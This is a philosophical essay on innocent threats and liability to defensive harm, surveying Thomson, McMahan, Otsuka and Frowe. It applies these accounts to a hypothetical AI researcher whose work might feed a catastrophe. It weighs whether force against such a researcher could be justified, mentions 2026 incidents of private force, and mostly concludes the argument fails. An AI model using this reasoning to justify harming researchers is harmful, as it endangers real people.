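# Innocent threats and AI researchers: can someone who is not to blame for a danger be liable to defensive harm?

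## Innocent threats, liability and the argument about AI researchers

The ethics of self-defence is about when one person may harm or kill another to stop a threat. The simplest cases involve someone who means harm, while the hard ones involve people who endanger others through no fault of their own. In one example, the wind blows a woman down a well, and she will crush the man trapped at the bottom. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, imagines a drugged and indoctrinated boy of about twelve who is about to kill a soldier. The woman and the boy are both innocent threats, meaning people who will harm someone but are not morally responsible for doing so. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such people keep all of their usual protection against harm.

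If a blameless person can lose protection against defensive harm, a scientist whose careful, well-meant work contributes to a disaster might lose some too. The question arises for AI researchers because many people, including some researchers, fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. No published work seems to apply the philosophers' accounts to AI researchers, so any verdict about them is an inference from cases about drivers, twins and trolleys.

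### Having a right against harm, and lacking one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls the plain case Murder. Attacker is jealous of Victim's success and is trying to kill him. Victim can save his own life only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks Victim may throw it, but they agree much less about why.

Ordinarily Attacker has a right that Victim not kill him, which means that Victim has a duty not to kill him. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called such a right a claim. He distinguished it from a privilege, or liberty, which is only the absence of a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shell on the beach, which you have a liberty to pick up if you have no duty to leave it there. On the usual view of Murder, Attacker lacks a claim against being killed, so Victim has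 no duty to hold back the grenade and has a liberty to throw it.

Attacker is what philosophers call liable to defensive harm. A person is liable when, in the circumstances, they have no right against a harm that would avert a threat, so the harm does not wrong them. If the grenade hits Attacker, he has no grounds for complaint and no claim to compensation afterwards. He also may not use counter-defence, which is force that a threatening person uses against someone who is defending against them. Philosophers disagree about whether he forfeited his right by attacking or never had a right that covered this kind of situation.

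The word "liable" can mislead because it sounds like a finding of guilt. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, separates liability from desert. If a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die. Liability gives no such reason. It attaches to a particular threat and a particular amount of harm, so someone liable to a harm that would stop one threat may keep her right against the same harm for any other purpose.

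Victim's permission in Murder rests on Attacker's liability. Other permissions to harm have a different basis. Suppose that a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and Engineer can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one man, Workman. Workman has done nothing and has lost no right. If Engineer may turn the trolley, she has a lesser-evil justification, which is a permission to infringe a right someone still has in order to prevent a much greater harm. Saving one life by taking another would not meet that standard, so a lesser-evil justification cannot explain Murder, where one person dies and one survives. Because the right survives, the person who infringes it also owes compensation. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, gives the example of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages. The walker does nothing wrong in breaking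 in, but still owes the owner for the window.

An excuse is different again, because it affects whether the person who acted is to blame but does not remove the rights of the person who got hurt. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, discusses Kimberly Ferzan's case of a man who kills a woman because he reasonably believes she is about to shoot him. She was an actor in a play, and her gun was unloaded. She was not liable to anything, and her death prevented no greater harm. McMahan thinks the man acted wrongly but reasonably, and so has a full excuse.

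The actor's death also shows why philosophers judge acts by two standards. The killing was wrong given the facts, but the man did nothing wrong given the evidence he had. Philosophers call the first judgement fact-relative and the second evidence-relative. The distinction will matter a good deal for anyone whose evidence about a danger is poor.

Whether someone is liable to be harmed is a separate question from whether anyone may harm her. Tadros points out in *Causation, Culpability and Liability* that harming a liable person can be wrong, for instance because the harm would spread to others, and that harming someone who is not liable can be permissible, as it may be with Workman. Some philosophers also defend a personal permission to give extra weight to one's own life, or to the lives of people close to one. A person under threat might appeal to that permission to justify harming an innocent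 threat who is not liable, though a stranger who came to help could not obviously do so.

### Fault, moral responsibility and causation

The argument about researchers depends on distinguishing three ways of being "responsible" for an accident that everyday talk confuses. A culpable person is blameworthy for what she does. A morally responsible person is connected to a threat through her own choice, whether or not she is to blame for it. A person can also cause a threat without choosing anything, as when her falling body endangers someone. The cases below come mostly from McMahan, with one from Tadros. The answers about moral responsibility follow McMahan's account, which other philosophers dispute.

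| Person | What happens | At fault? | Morally responsible for the threat? | A cause of the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Tries to kill Victim out of jealousy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken resident | Attacks a harmless stranger whom he reasonably takes for the stranger's twin, an escaped murderer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Careful driver | Loses control of a well-kept car through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian | No | Yes, slightly | Yes |
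| Phone user | Is about to press a button that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb | No | No | Yes |
| Falling man | Drops onto someone after a villain pushes him off a cliff | No | No | Yes |
| Letter-writer | Orders a killing in a letter that gets lost in the post, while someone else's order for the same killing arrives | Yes | No | No |

The letter-writer example shows that a person can be at fault without causing anything. Her letter never arrived, but she is as wicked as the person whose letter did. The falling man shows that the reverse is also possible, since he has caused a great deal without doing anything.

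The driver knew, as all drivers do, that driving carries a tiny risk of killing somebody, while the phone user had no reason to think that pressing the button was dangerous. McMahan therefore counts the driver as responsible and groups the phone user with the falling man, although both the driver and the phone user chose to act. The driver is a minimally responsible threat, meaning a person who blamelessly chose a risky act that turns out to threaten someone wrongfully. McMahan and Bazargan rank the driver and the mistaken resident differently. McMahan suspects that the resident comes closer than the driver to escaping liability, since he could hardly have discovered his error in time. Bazargan thinks the resident is more responsible than the driver, because the resident chooses to kill.

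Authors use the term "innocent threat" differently. McMahan's 2005 article uses it only for someone like the resident or the driver, who acts responsibly but without fault. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used it for a person who does not act at all. Helen Frowe, in her book *Defensive Killing*, applies it to anyone who poses a threat without being morally responsible for it. The term has Frowe's meaning here, which covers the falling man, the phone user and the drugged boy, but not the driver.

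Philosophers disagree about where on this scale liability begins. Ferzan holds that only culpable people are liable. McMahan and Michael Otsuka require only moral responsibility, which makes the driver liable but not the falling man. Thomson requires neither, since she thinks that even someone who merely falls can violate a right.

### The researcher and the five steps

A hypothetical researcher works for a firm that builds AI systems. She improves a training method, one of the procedures engineers use to shape how a system behaves, and believes, on good evidence, that her work makes AI safer. The firm later builds a more powerful system, partly using her method, and that system might cause a catastrophe. She intends no harm and has not been careless.

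She is plainly not like Attacker. She is not much like the falling man either, because she chose her work and could have chosen other work. So the title "innocent threat" may not fit her even if she is entirely blameless, and it may be that she is not a threat at all. An argument that she is nonetheless liable to defensive harm would need five steps:

1. Fault is not needed for liability. Someone can lack a right against defensive harm without being to blame for anything.
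2. The researcher poses a threat, or is morally responsible for one.
3. Her place in the causal chain does not exempt her, even though other people's decisions come between her work and any catastrophe.
4. A probability of harm suffices. Nobody has to show that the catastrophe will in fact happen.
5. The resistance is necessary and proportionate.

The argument needs every step, and each can fail separately. Anyone who agrees with Ferzan will reject the first step, because the researcher is not culpable. Someone who sides with McMahan against Ferzan may still think the researcher is more like the phone user than the driver, if she had no good reason to expect danger from her work.

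Suppose the researcher is like the driver. The driver is still a direct threat, because his car will hit and kill the pedestrian unless someone stops him, while the researcher would be at most an indirect threat, someone who endangers victims without being the one who kills them. Managers, engineers and users all make choices after she makes hers. Philosophers call these later choices intervening agency. Whether intervening agency reduces or removes liability is a separate dispute, and showing that liability does not require fault would not settle it.

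The fourth step has the least support. In the standard examples, it is a given that the car will hit the pedestrian, but the researcher's critics don't know how the research will turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deals mainly with fact-relative permissibility and reports that most of the debate has too, though work on uncertainty is growing.

Moral responsibility, blame and liability to defensive harm are separate matters. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns AI tools for attacking computer systems, considers the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to assign full moral responsibility for an outcome, by default, to everyone who causally contributed to it, whatever they intended. The paper replies that people who make tools are hard to blame for results they could not reasonably have foreseen, even though they still contributed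 causally. That seems right about blame. But on Thomson's or McMahan's account a person can be liable without being to blame, so a researcher who is blameless may still be liable. Assigning her a share of responsibility after a disaster also would not establish that anyone would have been justified in harming her beforehand to prevent it.

### What counts as resistance

"Resistance" in the fifth step covers everything from a hostile review to an assault. Criticism is the mildest form, and we can justify it without a theory of liability. The researcher has no right to other people's approval of her work, so her critics are exercising a liberty in Hohfeld's sense. The same is usually true of people who refuse to cooperate, such as a colleague who declines to join her project or a customer who declines to buy from her firm.

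Protest can harm her more, and some of it is illegal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the most widely accepted account of civil disobedience, which comes from John Rawls. He defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. It falls between legal protest on one side and militant protest and organised forcible resistance on the other.

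People can also resist through law, by asking a government to license the firm's systems or ban them. Law is backed by force, but wanting a ban doesn't commit anyone to accepting private force where no ban exists. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes the two on the grounds that official force, in a well-functioning state, comes from a small number of authorised sources, and people can predict and avoid it. A researcher can read a ban and stop, but she has no comparable way to avoid a stranger who has decided by himself that she is dangerous. Two incidents of April 2026, described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse*, suggest that private force, the most extreme form of resistance, is not just hypothetical.

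The fifth step contains two requirements, necessity and proportionality, and both get harder to meet as the harm grows, so a justification for one form of resistance does not carry over to the next. Necessity requires that no less harmful way of averting the threat is reasonably available. If Victim could reliably stop Attacker by breaking Attacker's arm, it would be wrong to throw a grenade instead. Proportionality requires that the harm done is not excessive for the good achieved. If Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can defend herself only with a flamethrower, Victoria may not use it, even though Angela is in the wrong.

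Narrow proportionality limits the harm that may be done to liable people, according to how much harm each is liable to. Wide proportionality limits the harm that may be done to everyone else, and is far stricter because those people still have their rights. Under the narrow version, showing that the researcher is liable to lose a contract would not show that she is liable to be injured. Bazargan, who treats necessity as part of liability, says that if a painful pinch were enough to stop the careful driver, the driver would be liable to the pinch and nothing worse. If he is right, and a licensing law would keep the dangerous system from running, the researcher is not liable to force, however dangerous the system would have been.

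## Thomson's view that a right can be violated without fault or agency

The argument about researchers begins with the claim that a person can be liable to defensive harm without being to blame for anything. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) defends an unusually strong version of this claim in *Self-Defense*. She thinks someone can violate your right not to be killed without being at fault, and even without doing anything. On her view, if killing him is the only way to prevent the violation, he has no right that you not kill him, so you may kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the causal account of liability, because liability depends on what a person will cause and not on what she knew, chose or intended.

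### When you may kill to save your life, and when you may not

Thomson starts with a case she calls Villainous Aggressor. You are standing in a meadow when a truck heads towards you. You step aside, the truck turns with you, and you see that the driver is a man who has long hated you. You can't outrun him, but you have an anti-tank gun. Thomson thinks you may blow up the truck and kill the driver. She insists that you would be doing nothing wrong, not just that you would have an excuse. But if you could stop the driver just by waving the gun and shouting, you would have to do that instead.

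Innocent Aggressor is the same except that a villain has just injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The driver is not to blame, but he will still kill you. Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck. She rejects the suggestions that the villainous driver should be treated differently because he is a worse person or because he deserves punishment. The drugged driver could be a thoroughly bad man too, since we know only that he is blameless for this attack. Private people also have no business handing out punishments, and desert wouldn't explain why you may kill the villainous driver only if you need to.

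In the third case, Innocent Threat, you are sunbathing on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You only have time to shift your awning, which will send him past the deck to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks you may shift it. She uses "innocent threat" in a narrow sense that excludes the drugged driver, who is also an innocent threat in the wider sense.

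All three men will kill you unless you kill them. Thomson includes the fat man, who is only falling, because she thinks killing doesn't require aggression, though one might prefer to say that the fall will kill you. Suppose that a piano and a safe fall off a roof, and one of them lands on Alfred and kills him. If we ask which one killed him, "the piano" can be the right answer. She concludes that whenever a thing falls on a person and the fall kills him, the thing has killed him. This idea of killing is undemanding, but in her examples the killer is always whatever strikes the victim.

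In other cases you may not kill someone to save yourself. Thomson describes three kinds, and in each the person you would kill is a bystander:

- **Substituting a bystander.** A villain has sent a trolley towards you, and you can turn it only onto a track where someone else is standing.
- **Using a bystander.** You can stop the trolley only by shooting a heavy man on a footpath above the track, so that he falls and crushes the mechanism on its roof.
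- **Riding roughshod over a bystander.** A villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a bridge that holds one person. There is already a man on it, and if you rush onto it he will fall into the valley.

Suppose you work on a subway track and a train is coming. You could drag another workman out of the only alcove and take his place, crush him by forcing your way in beside him, or, if there were no alcove, use him to stop the train by shoving him in front of it. Thomson doubts that using him is the worst of the three, and she sees no moral difference between them. In each case, the workman was not going to kill you.

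These verdicts apply to cases where one person's life is at stake against one other's. Thomson thinks a third party may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one, although she doesn't try to explain why in this article. She also sets aside war, where the stakes extend beyond the people in the example.

### From your right to his lack of one

It would be simplest to say that you may kill anyone who will otherwise kill you. Thomson thinks that can't be the whole explanation. Once you have aimed your gun at the villainous driver, you will kill him unless he kills you, and nobody thinks that this entitles him to shoot you. Something has to distinguish his position from yours, and her suggestion is that he is about to violate your rights. Put in order, her argument about any of the three men is this:

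1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he lacks a right that you not kill him.

The argument is easy to accept for the villain, who, we ordinarily say, has forfeited his right by attacking. The drugged driver is harder, because we tend to assume that only people at fault violate rights. Thomson answers with Hohfeld's distinction between claims and privileges. The drugged driver surely has no privilege of killing you, any more than the villain has. Because he lacks that privilege, he has a duty to you not to kill you, so you have a claim that he not do it. If he does kill you, he infringes that claim. The drug completely excuses him, but it doesn't make the killing permissible.

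This reflects a more general view that whether someone would be at fault for doing something has no bearing on whether he may do it. Thomson imagines a man who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he believes is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. He may give it to her because she needs it to live, even though he would be gravely at fault. The drugged driver, by contrast, would do something impermissible without being at fault.

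The fat man's case needs further argument, because he isn't acting. Thomson says there are good reasons to think that violating a right doesn't require agency either, but she gives little argument for this in the article. The closest she comes is a footnote about an observation by the philosopher Frances Kamm. If the falling man could change direction, he would be morally required to make a larger sacrifice to avoid landing on you than a passer-by would be to save you, though Kamm doubts that he would have to accept death. Thomson thinks the difference is easy to explain if the falling man would violate your right by landing on you. This is some evidence for her view, but Kamm's observation is about a man who can change direction, unlike the man in Innocent Threat.

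Thomson expects some readers to insist that no one can violate a right without fault, or without agency. She guesses that these readers also think you would have only an excuse for killing the drugged driver or the fat man. If so, their disagreement supports her account of the connection between rights and self-defence, because they accept the connection and disagree with her only about who violates a right.

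The step from the three premises to the conclusion also needs defending. Thomson says the conclusion surely follows, but it depends on the further principle that a person who is about to violate your right not to be killed has no right against being killed when nothing else will stop him. McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, argues that nothing supports this principle except the verdicts it was meant to explain. As he reads her, a person's rights are just moral constraints on other people. Saying that the attacker lacks a right would then only mean that you may attack him, so it couldn't explain why you may.

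McMahan imagines a blameless attacker with a knife. On Thomson's view, the attacker keeps his right not to be killed if his victim is a martial arts expert who can easily disarm him, but loses it if she can save herself only by shooting him. It is strange for someone's basic rights to depend on how well his victim can fight. This objection seems to me fair against the last step of Thomson's argument, though it doesn't make the rest of it empty. The driver is about to violate your right and the man on the bridge isn't, which is a real difference even if Thomson hasn't shown why it should make the driver lose his protection.

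### Fighting back, outside help and proportionality

If Thomson is right, the people you may kill in self-defence may not defend themselves against you. She imagines the villainous driver shooting his victim, Alice, and then telling a judge that Alice was going to kill him. For this plea to work, he would have to show that he had a right that Alice not kill him, but he had lost that right by driving at her. Thomson concludes that the drugged driver and the fat man may not defend themselves either, even though they are blameless.

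Thomson argues against the objection that morality no longer constrains you once another person is going to kill you, so that even the villain may shoot back. If the threat of being killed releases you from morality, she argues, the threat of dying in some other way should too. A starving prisoner could then eat a baby whom his captors had put in his cell, and she assumes we don't want to accept that.

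Thomson thinks third parties may help you because your permission to defend yourself depends on an impersonal fact about rights, not on your special stake in your own life. If you have no anti-tank gun but a stranger has one, the stranger may stop the truck. He isn't obliged to, and sometimes he should leave people to defend themselves, though not usually when a life is at stake. She thinks the victim's permission to kill, the stranger's permission to help and the attacker's lack of permission to fight back all have the same source, so anyone who denies one should deny the others.

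Proportionality comes from the same source, since some rights are more stringent than others. You may not kill a man to stop him taking your hat, even if he is a villain, because your right to the hat is much less stringent than the right not to be killed. But Thomson thinks you may kill an attacker who would otherwise blind you or cut off your legs, whether or not he is at fault. She is less sure about threats in between, and leaves open whether fault matters if the attacker would take only your left foot. So her claim that fault is irrelevant covers only threats that are grave enough or trivial enough.

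McMahan thinks Thomson's account is wrong about people whose threats are justified. He imagines a pilot who is justified in bombing a military target even though the raid will kill innocent civilians nearby. The civilians have a right not to be killed, and the pilot is about to infringe it. On Thomson's account, he therefore lacks a right against them and may not defend himself if they try to shoot him down. McMahan finds it hard to believe that a justified action could make him lose that right. He suggests revising the account so that people lose their rights only by threatening someone else's rights *unjustifiably*. The civilians may then defend themselves, and the pilot may defend himself against them.

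Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In Defense of No One*, question a different claim that Thomson shares with many of her opponents. They deny that a person must threaten to wrong somebody to be liable, and think it is enough that she acts impermissibly all things considered. One of their reasons is that some choices determine which people will exist. Such a choice may wrong nobody if the people it affects have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed, yet it can seem to make the person who makes it liable.

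### Falling stones and blocked exits

The best-known objection to Thomson is that her view makes it too easy to violate a right. A falling stone has no more right to kill you than the fat man does. If lacking that right is enough to put the fat man under a duty not to kill you, it should be enough to put the stone under the same duty, and the stone would violate your rights by hitting you. Jeff McMahan, Michael Otsuka, Noam Zohar and David Rodin have all made versions of this objection. McMahan argues that moral constraints can apply only to what responsible agents do, so they can't apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger. He thinks they can't apply to the drugged driver or the fat man either, because the driver is no more responsible than the tiger and the fat man is no more an agent than the boulder. He adds that if animals have rights and agency doesn't matter, we would always be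 permitted to stop predators from killing their prey.

The objection is to Thomson's use of Hohfeld. She infers "he has a duty not to" from "he has no privilege of killing you". The inference is safe for anyone who can have duties, but it fails for stones, which lack privileges only because they have no moral standing.

Kamm has offered a reply on Thomson's behalf, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with some sympathy. If rights belong only to moral agents, then anyone who believes that the falling person has a right not to be killed presumably also believes that she is a moral agent. Thomson can therefore restrict her account to moral agents, which excludes stones. The entry adds that people can fail in their duties without exercising agency. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you have broken your promise, even if you had no control over forgetting.

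This deals with stones, and probably with tigers, but I am less sure that it deals with the fat man. Someone who forgets a lunch could usually have written it down, which may be why we are willing to say that she failed in a duty. The fat man could not have done anything earlier to avoid falling on you. One can accept that he is the kind of being who has duties and still doubt that he can have one about where he lands after someone has pushed him off a cliff.

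Helen Frowe's objection is about obstructors, people who block the victim's escape from a danger that comes from elsewhere. Suppose a building is on fire and someone maliciously stands in the only way out. He is plausibly liable to defensive harm. On Thomson's account, this would have to be because he is about to violate your right. But on her account violating a right requires neither fault nor agency, so his malice can't make the difference, and a person who blocks the exit innocently, perhaps without knowing you are there, must be liable too. Thomson doesn't accept this. She says you plainly may not topple the man on the narrow bridge, who is an innocent obstructor.

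McMahan's overcrowded lifeboat raises a similar problem for Thomson. Everyone climbed aboard at about the same time, and the boat will sink unless someone leaves. Each passenger's weight endangers the rest, so Thomson's view seems to imply that each is about to violate the others' rights. It is more sensible to say that they are all bystanders endangered by their circumstances. Thomson might reply that nobody has a right not to be endangered in that way. McMahan then adds a misanthrope who has a life jacket and got in hoping to sink the boat. He clearly threatens the others' rights, but he weighs no more than they do, and only his culpability sets him apart.

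Thomson argues that fault isn't necessary for someone to lack a right against defensive killing. She could add that fault is sometimes sufficient, so that the malicious obstructor and the misanthrope are liable because they are culpable, and their innocent counterparts are not liable at all. That would give her the right answers, but she would then have two grounds of liability where she had hoped for one, and her account would depend heavily on the distinction between people who will kill you and people who are merely in your way.

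### Clark's argument from acting "as if" people lacked rights

A recent argument about one of its rivals gives the causal account some support. Jonathan Quong holds that people make themselves liable when they treat others as lacking rights that those others in fact have. The mistaken resident does this, because he acts as though the murderer's harmless twin had lost his right not to be attacked. In Quong's view, the careful driver isn't liable, because she makes no mistake about what rights pedestrians have.

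According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark argued in 2026 that Quong's account exempts too many people from liability because it leaves out two kinds of mistake. Some people make no mistake about anyone's rights but are wrong about whether they are endangering anyone. A demolition worker who reasonably but wrongly believes that a building is empty would be an example. Others know that their victims have rights but wrongly believe that they have a lesser-evil justification for infringing them. Clark thinks that either kind of mistake can make a person liable.

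He goes on to argue that the most plausible understanding of treating someone "as if" she lacked rights best supports Thomson's account. The phrase could mean doing something to her that would be permissible only if she had no right against it. The demolition worker is about to do that to the person inside, whatever he believes. On this reading, his liability depends on the violation of that person's right rather than on his state of mind.

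The argument is most useful to someone who already finds Quong's idea attractive, because it shows that the idea leads back to Thomson's view. It doesn't explain how the fat man could have a duty, and it doesn't distinguish a man who blocks the exit innocently from one who does so out of malice.

### The researcher in the derivation

The following is an inference from these accounts. Suppose people fear that the system built partly with the hypothetical researcher's method will kill them.

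The first premise holds for her as it holds for everyone. Other people have a right that she not kill them.

The second premise is that if the researcher kills them, she will violate that right. She had good evidence that her work made AI safer and she took care, but on Thomson's view those facts affect whether we should blame her, not whether she had a privilege of killing anyone. The premise doesn't require a villain either, since Thomson says her verdict on the fat man would be the same if a gust of wind had blown him off the cliff. The falling-stone objection doesn't help the researcher, because she acts. A critic of her work needs to claim only that people can violate rights without fault, and can give up the more doubtful claim that they can do so without agency. Clark's two kinds of mistake also fit her. She may wrongly believe that her method endangers nobody, or accept that it is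 dangerous and wrongly believe that the benefits justify the danger.

McMahan's amendment gives the researcher a possible defence. If only unjustified threats cost people their rights, it matters whether her work was in fact justified, not just whether it seemed so to her. Someone who thinks it was justified, because it made a dangerous technology safer than it would otherwise have been, could say that she keeps her right even if some people die as a result. A reader who thinks rights can't be violated without fault doesn't need the amendment, because he will already have rejected the argument.

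The derivation is weakest at its third premise, that the researcher will kill them unless they kill her. Thomson's drivers and her fat man are certain to kill, and she leaves open what to say when an attacker will only probably do harm. They also kill by hitting the victim, whereas if a catastrophe came from the researcher's work, it would come through a system that other people built and chose to run. It is far from clear that she would have killed its victims, even in the undemanding sense in which a piano can kill. Nor is it clear that stopping her would save them, since her firm already has the method.

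Thomson's remarks about bystanders make the difficulty worse for the critic. Bystanders clearly include people who play no causal part in your danger and exclude those who play more than a minimal part, such as the person about to kill you. Thomson allows that someone whose involvement is minimal "in one or another respect" may also count as a bystander, but she doesn't say which respects. A researcher's involvement might be minimal because her method added little to the finished system, or because the firm would have built the system without it. If either reason makes the researcher a bystander, she has her full right not to be killed, like the man on the bridge.

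If the researcher's method instead mattered a great deal, she isn't a bystander, but it doesn't follow that she has lost her right. Thomson says that people other than bystanders may arguably have the same protection, and her only argument that someone lacks it depends on the premise that he will kill. So her remarks about bystanders don't clearly protect a person who contributes substantially to a danger but isn't the one who kills, and her argument doesn't show that such a person is unprotected. To show that the researcher has lost her right, a critic would have to add a principle about people who contribute to killings that others carry out, and *Self-Defense* doesn't supply one.

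The number of lives at stake could provide a lesser-evil justification for harming the researcher, like the one a third party has for turning a trolley from five people onto one, but it wouldn't show that the researcher is liable. Thomson also warns that saving a net four lives doesn't justify every way of doing it. For example, you may not feed a neighbour's baby to five starving people.

On Thomson's account, a person may fight back against someone trying to kill her if and only if she has a right not to be killed. If the researcher lacked that right, she would have to let an assailant kill her, and strangers with no connection to the danger could join the attack. Most people would say that she may defend herself, and anyone who agrees has a reason, on Thomson's terms, to think that she has not lost her right.

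## Otsuka's argument that an innocent threat has the same protection as a bystander

Thomson thinks you may kill a man who is falling towards you, but not a man who is standing on the only bridge you can escape across. Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, argued that you may not kill either of them. In his view, someone who endangers you without being at all responsible for the danger has as much protection as someone who has nothing to do with it. McMahan independently published a similar argument in the same year. The argument concerns cases where killing one person would save one other:

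1. It is wrong to kill a bystander to save one life.
2. Killing an innocent threat is morally on a par with killing a bystander.
3. So it is wrong to kill an innocent threat to save one life.

Philosophers call the second premise the Moral Equivalence Thesis. Otsuka defines a bystander as someone who neither endangers your life nor is responsible for whatever does. If the wind blows a woman down a well and you are at the bottom, she doesn't meet the first condition, because she will crush you. But she is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, and Otsuka thinks responsibility is what matters. McMahan explains that killing either of them would be wrong because neither has forfeited her right not to be killed, and taking one life to save another doesn't count as a lesser evil.

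Otsuka uses "innocent threat" only for people who endanger you as physical objects, like the falling woman. He calls people who mean to kill you but aren't responsible for that intention "innocent aggressors". The wider meaning of "innocent threat" covers both groups. Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (4)*, gives the example of an aggressor whose drink has been spiked with a powerful drug. Otsuka thinks you may not kill innocent aggressors either, unless they have permanently lost the capacity for moral agency, which he thinks gives them a lower moral status.

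### From the trolley to the alcove

Otsuka first supported the Moral Equivalence Thesis with three cases, which Smith (2023) sets out in *Refuting Otsuka's Moral Equivalence Thesis*. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill you unless you throw a bomb at it, and the explosion will also kill someone standing nearby. In the second, the bomb will kill someone inside the trolley. In the third, somebody has pushed an innocent woman off a tall building, and she will land on you, killing you but surviving herself, unless you vaporise her with a ray gun.

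Otsuka argues that if you may not throw the bomb in the first case, you may not throw it in the second, because where the innocent person is makes no moral difference. The third case differs from the second only in that a woman's falling body, rather than a trolley, is about to hit you. She has no more control over her body than the passenger has over the trolley, so Otsuka concludes that she is in effect a bystander to her own fall.

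Otsuka thought that vaporising the woman was worse than throwing the bomb. The passenger's death is a side effect of destroying the trolley, whereas you would kill the woman as a means of survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle behind this comparison, that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Otsuka even compared vaporising the woman to killing a bystander for food when you are starving.

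A reader can go through the three cases backwards, which is a problem for the argument. As Smith reports, McMahan worried that anyone who thinks you may vaporise the falling woman will readily accept that you may throw the bomb too, since side effects are usually easier to justify. McMahan therefore changed the second case so that a person is tied to the front of the trolley, which will explode if her heart stops, and you can save yourself only by shooting her. But Frowe (2008), in *Equating Innocent Threats and Bystanders*, argued that someone tied to an oncoming trolley is part of the threat, and that you may kill her.

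Otsuka came to agree with McMahan's worry but rejected his replacement. In 2016 he turned to Alcove, a version of Thomson's subway case in which your only refuge from the train is a tiny alcove with someone already in it. Most people agree with Thomson that you may neither crush the occupant nor throw her out. But as with the falling woman, you will die if she stays where she is, through no choice of hers, and you would kill her only to get her out of the way. Otsuka argues that if you may not kill the occupant, you may not kill the falling woman either.

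Jonathan Quong's work suggests a way to resist the comparison. He thinks people have a right to the space their bodies occupy. If so, you would be taking the occupant's space in Alcove, whereas the falling woman is about to take yours. Otsuka replies that you have a legitimate claim to shelter in the alcove even though you got there second. Smith sides with Quong and appeals to the old legal idea of finders keepers, including an English case in which a man successfully sued an airline that had sold a gold bracelet he found at Heathrow. Smith admits that the analogy is imperfect, and it is weak, because we can learn very little about who has to die from a rule about who keeps a bracelet. Quong's own point is better, since being first in the alcove does seem to matter, though it is less clear that it matters enough to justify treating the two killings differently.

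### Frowe's reply: removing someone and using someone

Frowe's main objection is that Otsuka conflates two ways of killing a person as a means. The distinction comes from Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), which defends a version of the doctrine of double effect on the grounds that some harmful choices presume that the victim is available for one's purposes. Quinn separated harmful acts that benefit "from the presence of the victim" from those that remove "an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". Philosophers now call the first kind exploitative and the second eliminative.

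A starving man who kills a bystander for food acts exploitatively, because he needs her to be there. A man in a well who vaporises a woman falling towards him acts eliminatively, because he would be better off if she had never come near him. Quinn suggested that exploitative harm is harder to justify, and Otsuka's comparison with eating a bystander shows why that is plausible. McMahan concedes that the comparison goes too far, and that he too overlooked the distinction in 1994.

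In her book *Defensive Killing*, Frowe adds a classification of the people around a danger. Barry (2018), in *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, illustrates it with a heavy cart rolling downhill towards a woman called Vicky. The last column gives Frowe's view of what Vicky may do to save herself if the person is not at all responsible for the danger to her.

| Person | Connection to the danger | Frowe's category | May Vicky kill this person? |
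|---|---|---|---|
| Dirk | Pushed the cart | Direct threat | Yes, although he is not liable |
| Ollie | Is sitting where he blocks her escape | Indirect threat | No |
| Alice | Is standing on the hillside, out of the way | Bystander | No |

Ollie wouldn't kill Vicky himself, but he counts as an indirect threat because his presence stops her from escaping. Thomson, Otsuka and McMahan had all called people like him bystanders. Frowe thinks this is a mistake, because Ollie plays the same causal role as someone who maliciously blocks the exit of a burning building, and that person clearly contributes to the danger.

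Frowe defines a bystander as someone who doesn't endanger the victim by what she does or where she is, and whose presence doesn't reduce the victim's permissible ways of defending himself, but whom it would help him to harm. Alice meets this definition if, for example, Vicky could stop the cart by pushing her in front of it. Killing a bystander to save yourself therefore always means using her. If you had a reason to want her out of the way, or if your defence would kill her as a side effect, she would not be a bystander in Frowe's sense.

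Suppose that an attack on a military target would kill children who live nearby. The children aren't physically in anyone's way, but their deaths would be a reason not to attack. Philosophers call people in this position moral obstacles. Frowe classes them as indirect threats, which is odd because most people would call the children innocent bystanders. McMahan notices this but doesn't press the objection, because he thinks the disagreement is about morality, not words.

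Frowe uses these definitions to reply to Otsuka. Killing a bystander is always exploitative, killing an innocent threat is eliminative, and exploitative killing is harder to justify, so the Moral Equivalence Thesis is false. This means you can't infer that killing the falling woman is wrong from the fact that killing a bystander is wrong, but Frowe still needs a separate argument that killing the woman is permissible.

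### McMahan's repair

McMahan thinks Frowe has changed the vocabulary without touching the argument. When he and Otsuka wrote about bystanders, they meant to include people like the man on the bridge. Frowe may call him an indirect threat if she likes, but she agrees that you may not kill him to save one life if he is not responsible for being there. McMahan therefore restates the argument in her terms:

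1. It is normally wrong to kill an indirect threat who is not responsible for the danger in order to save one person, whether you kill her to get her out of the way or as a side effect.
2. Nothing about killing a direct threat who is not responsible makes it easier to justify than killing such an indirect threat.
3. So it is normally wrong to kill a direct threat who is not responsible in order to save one person.

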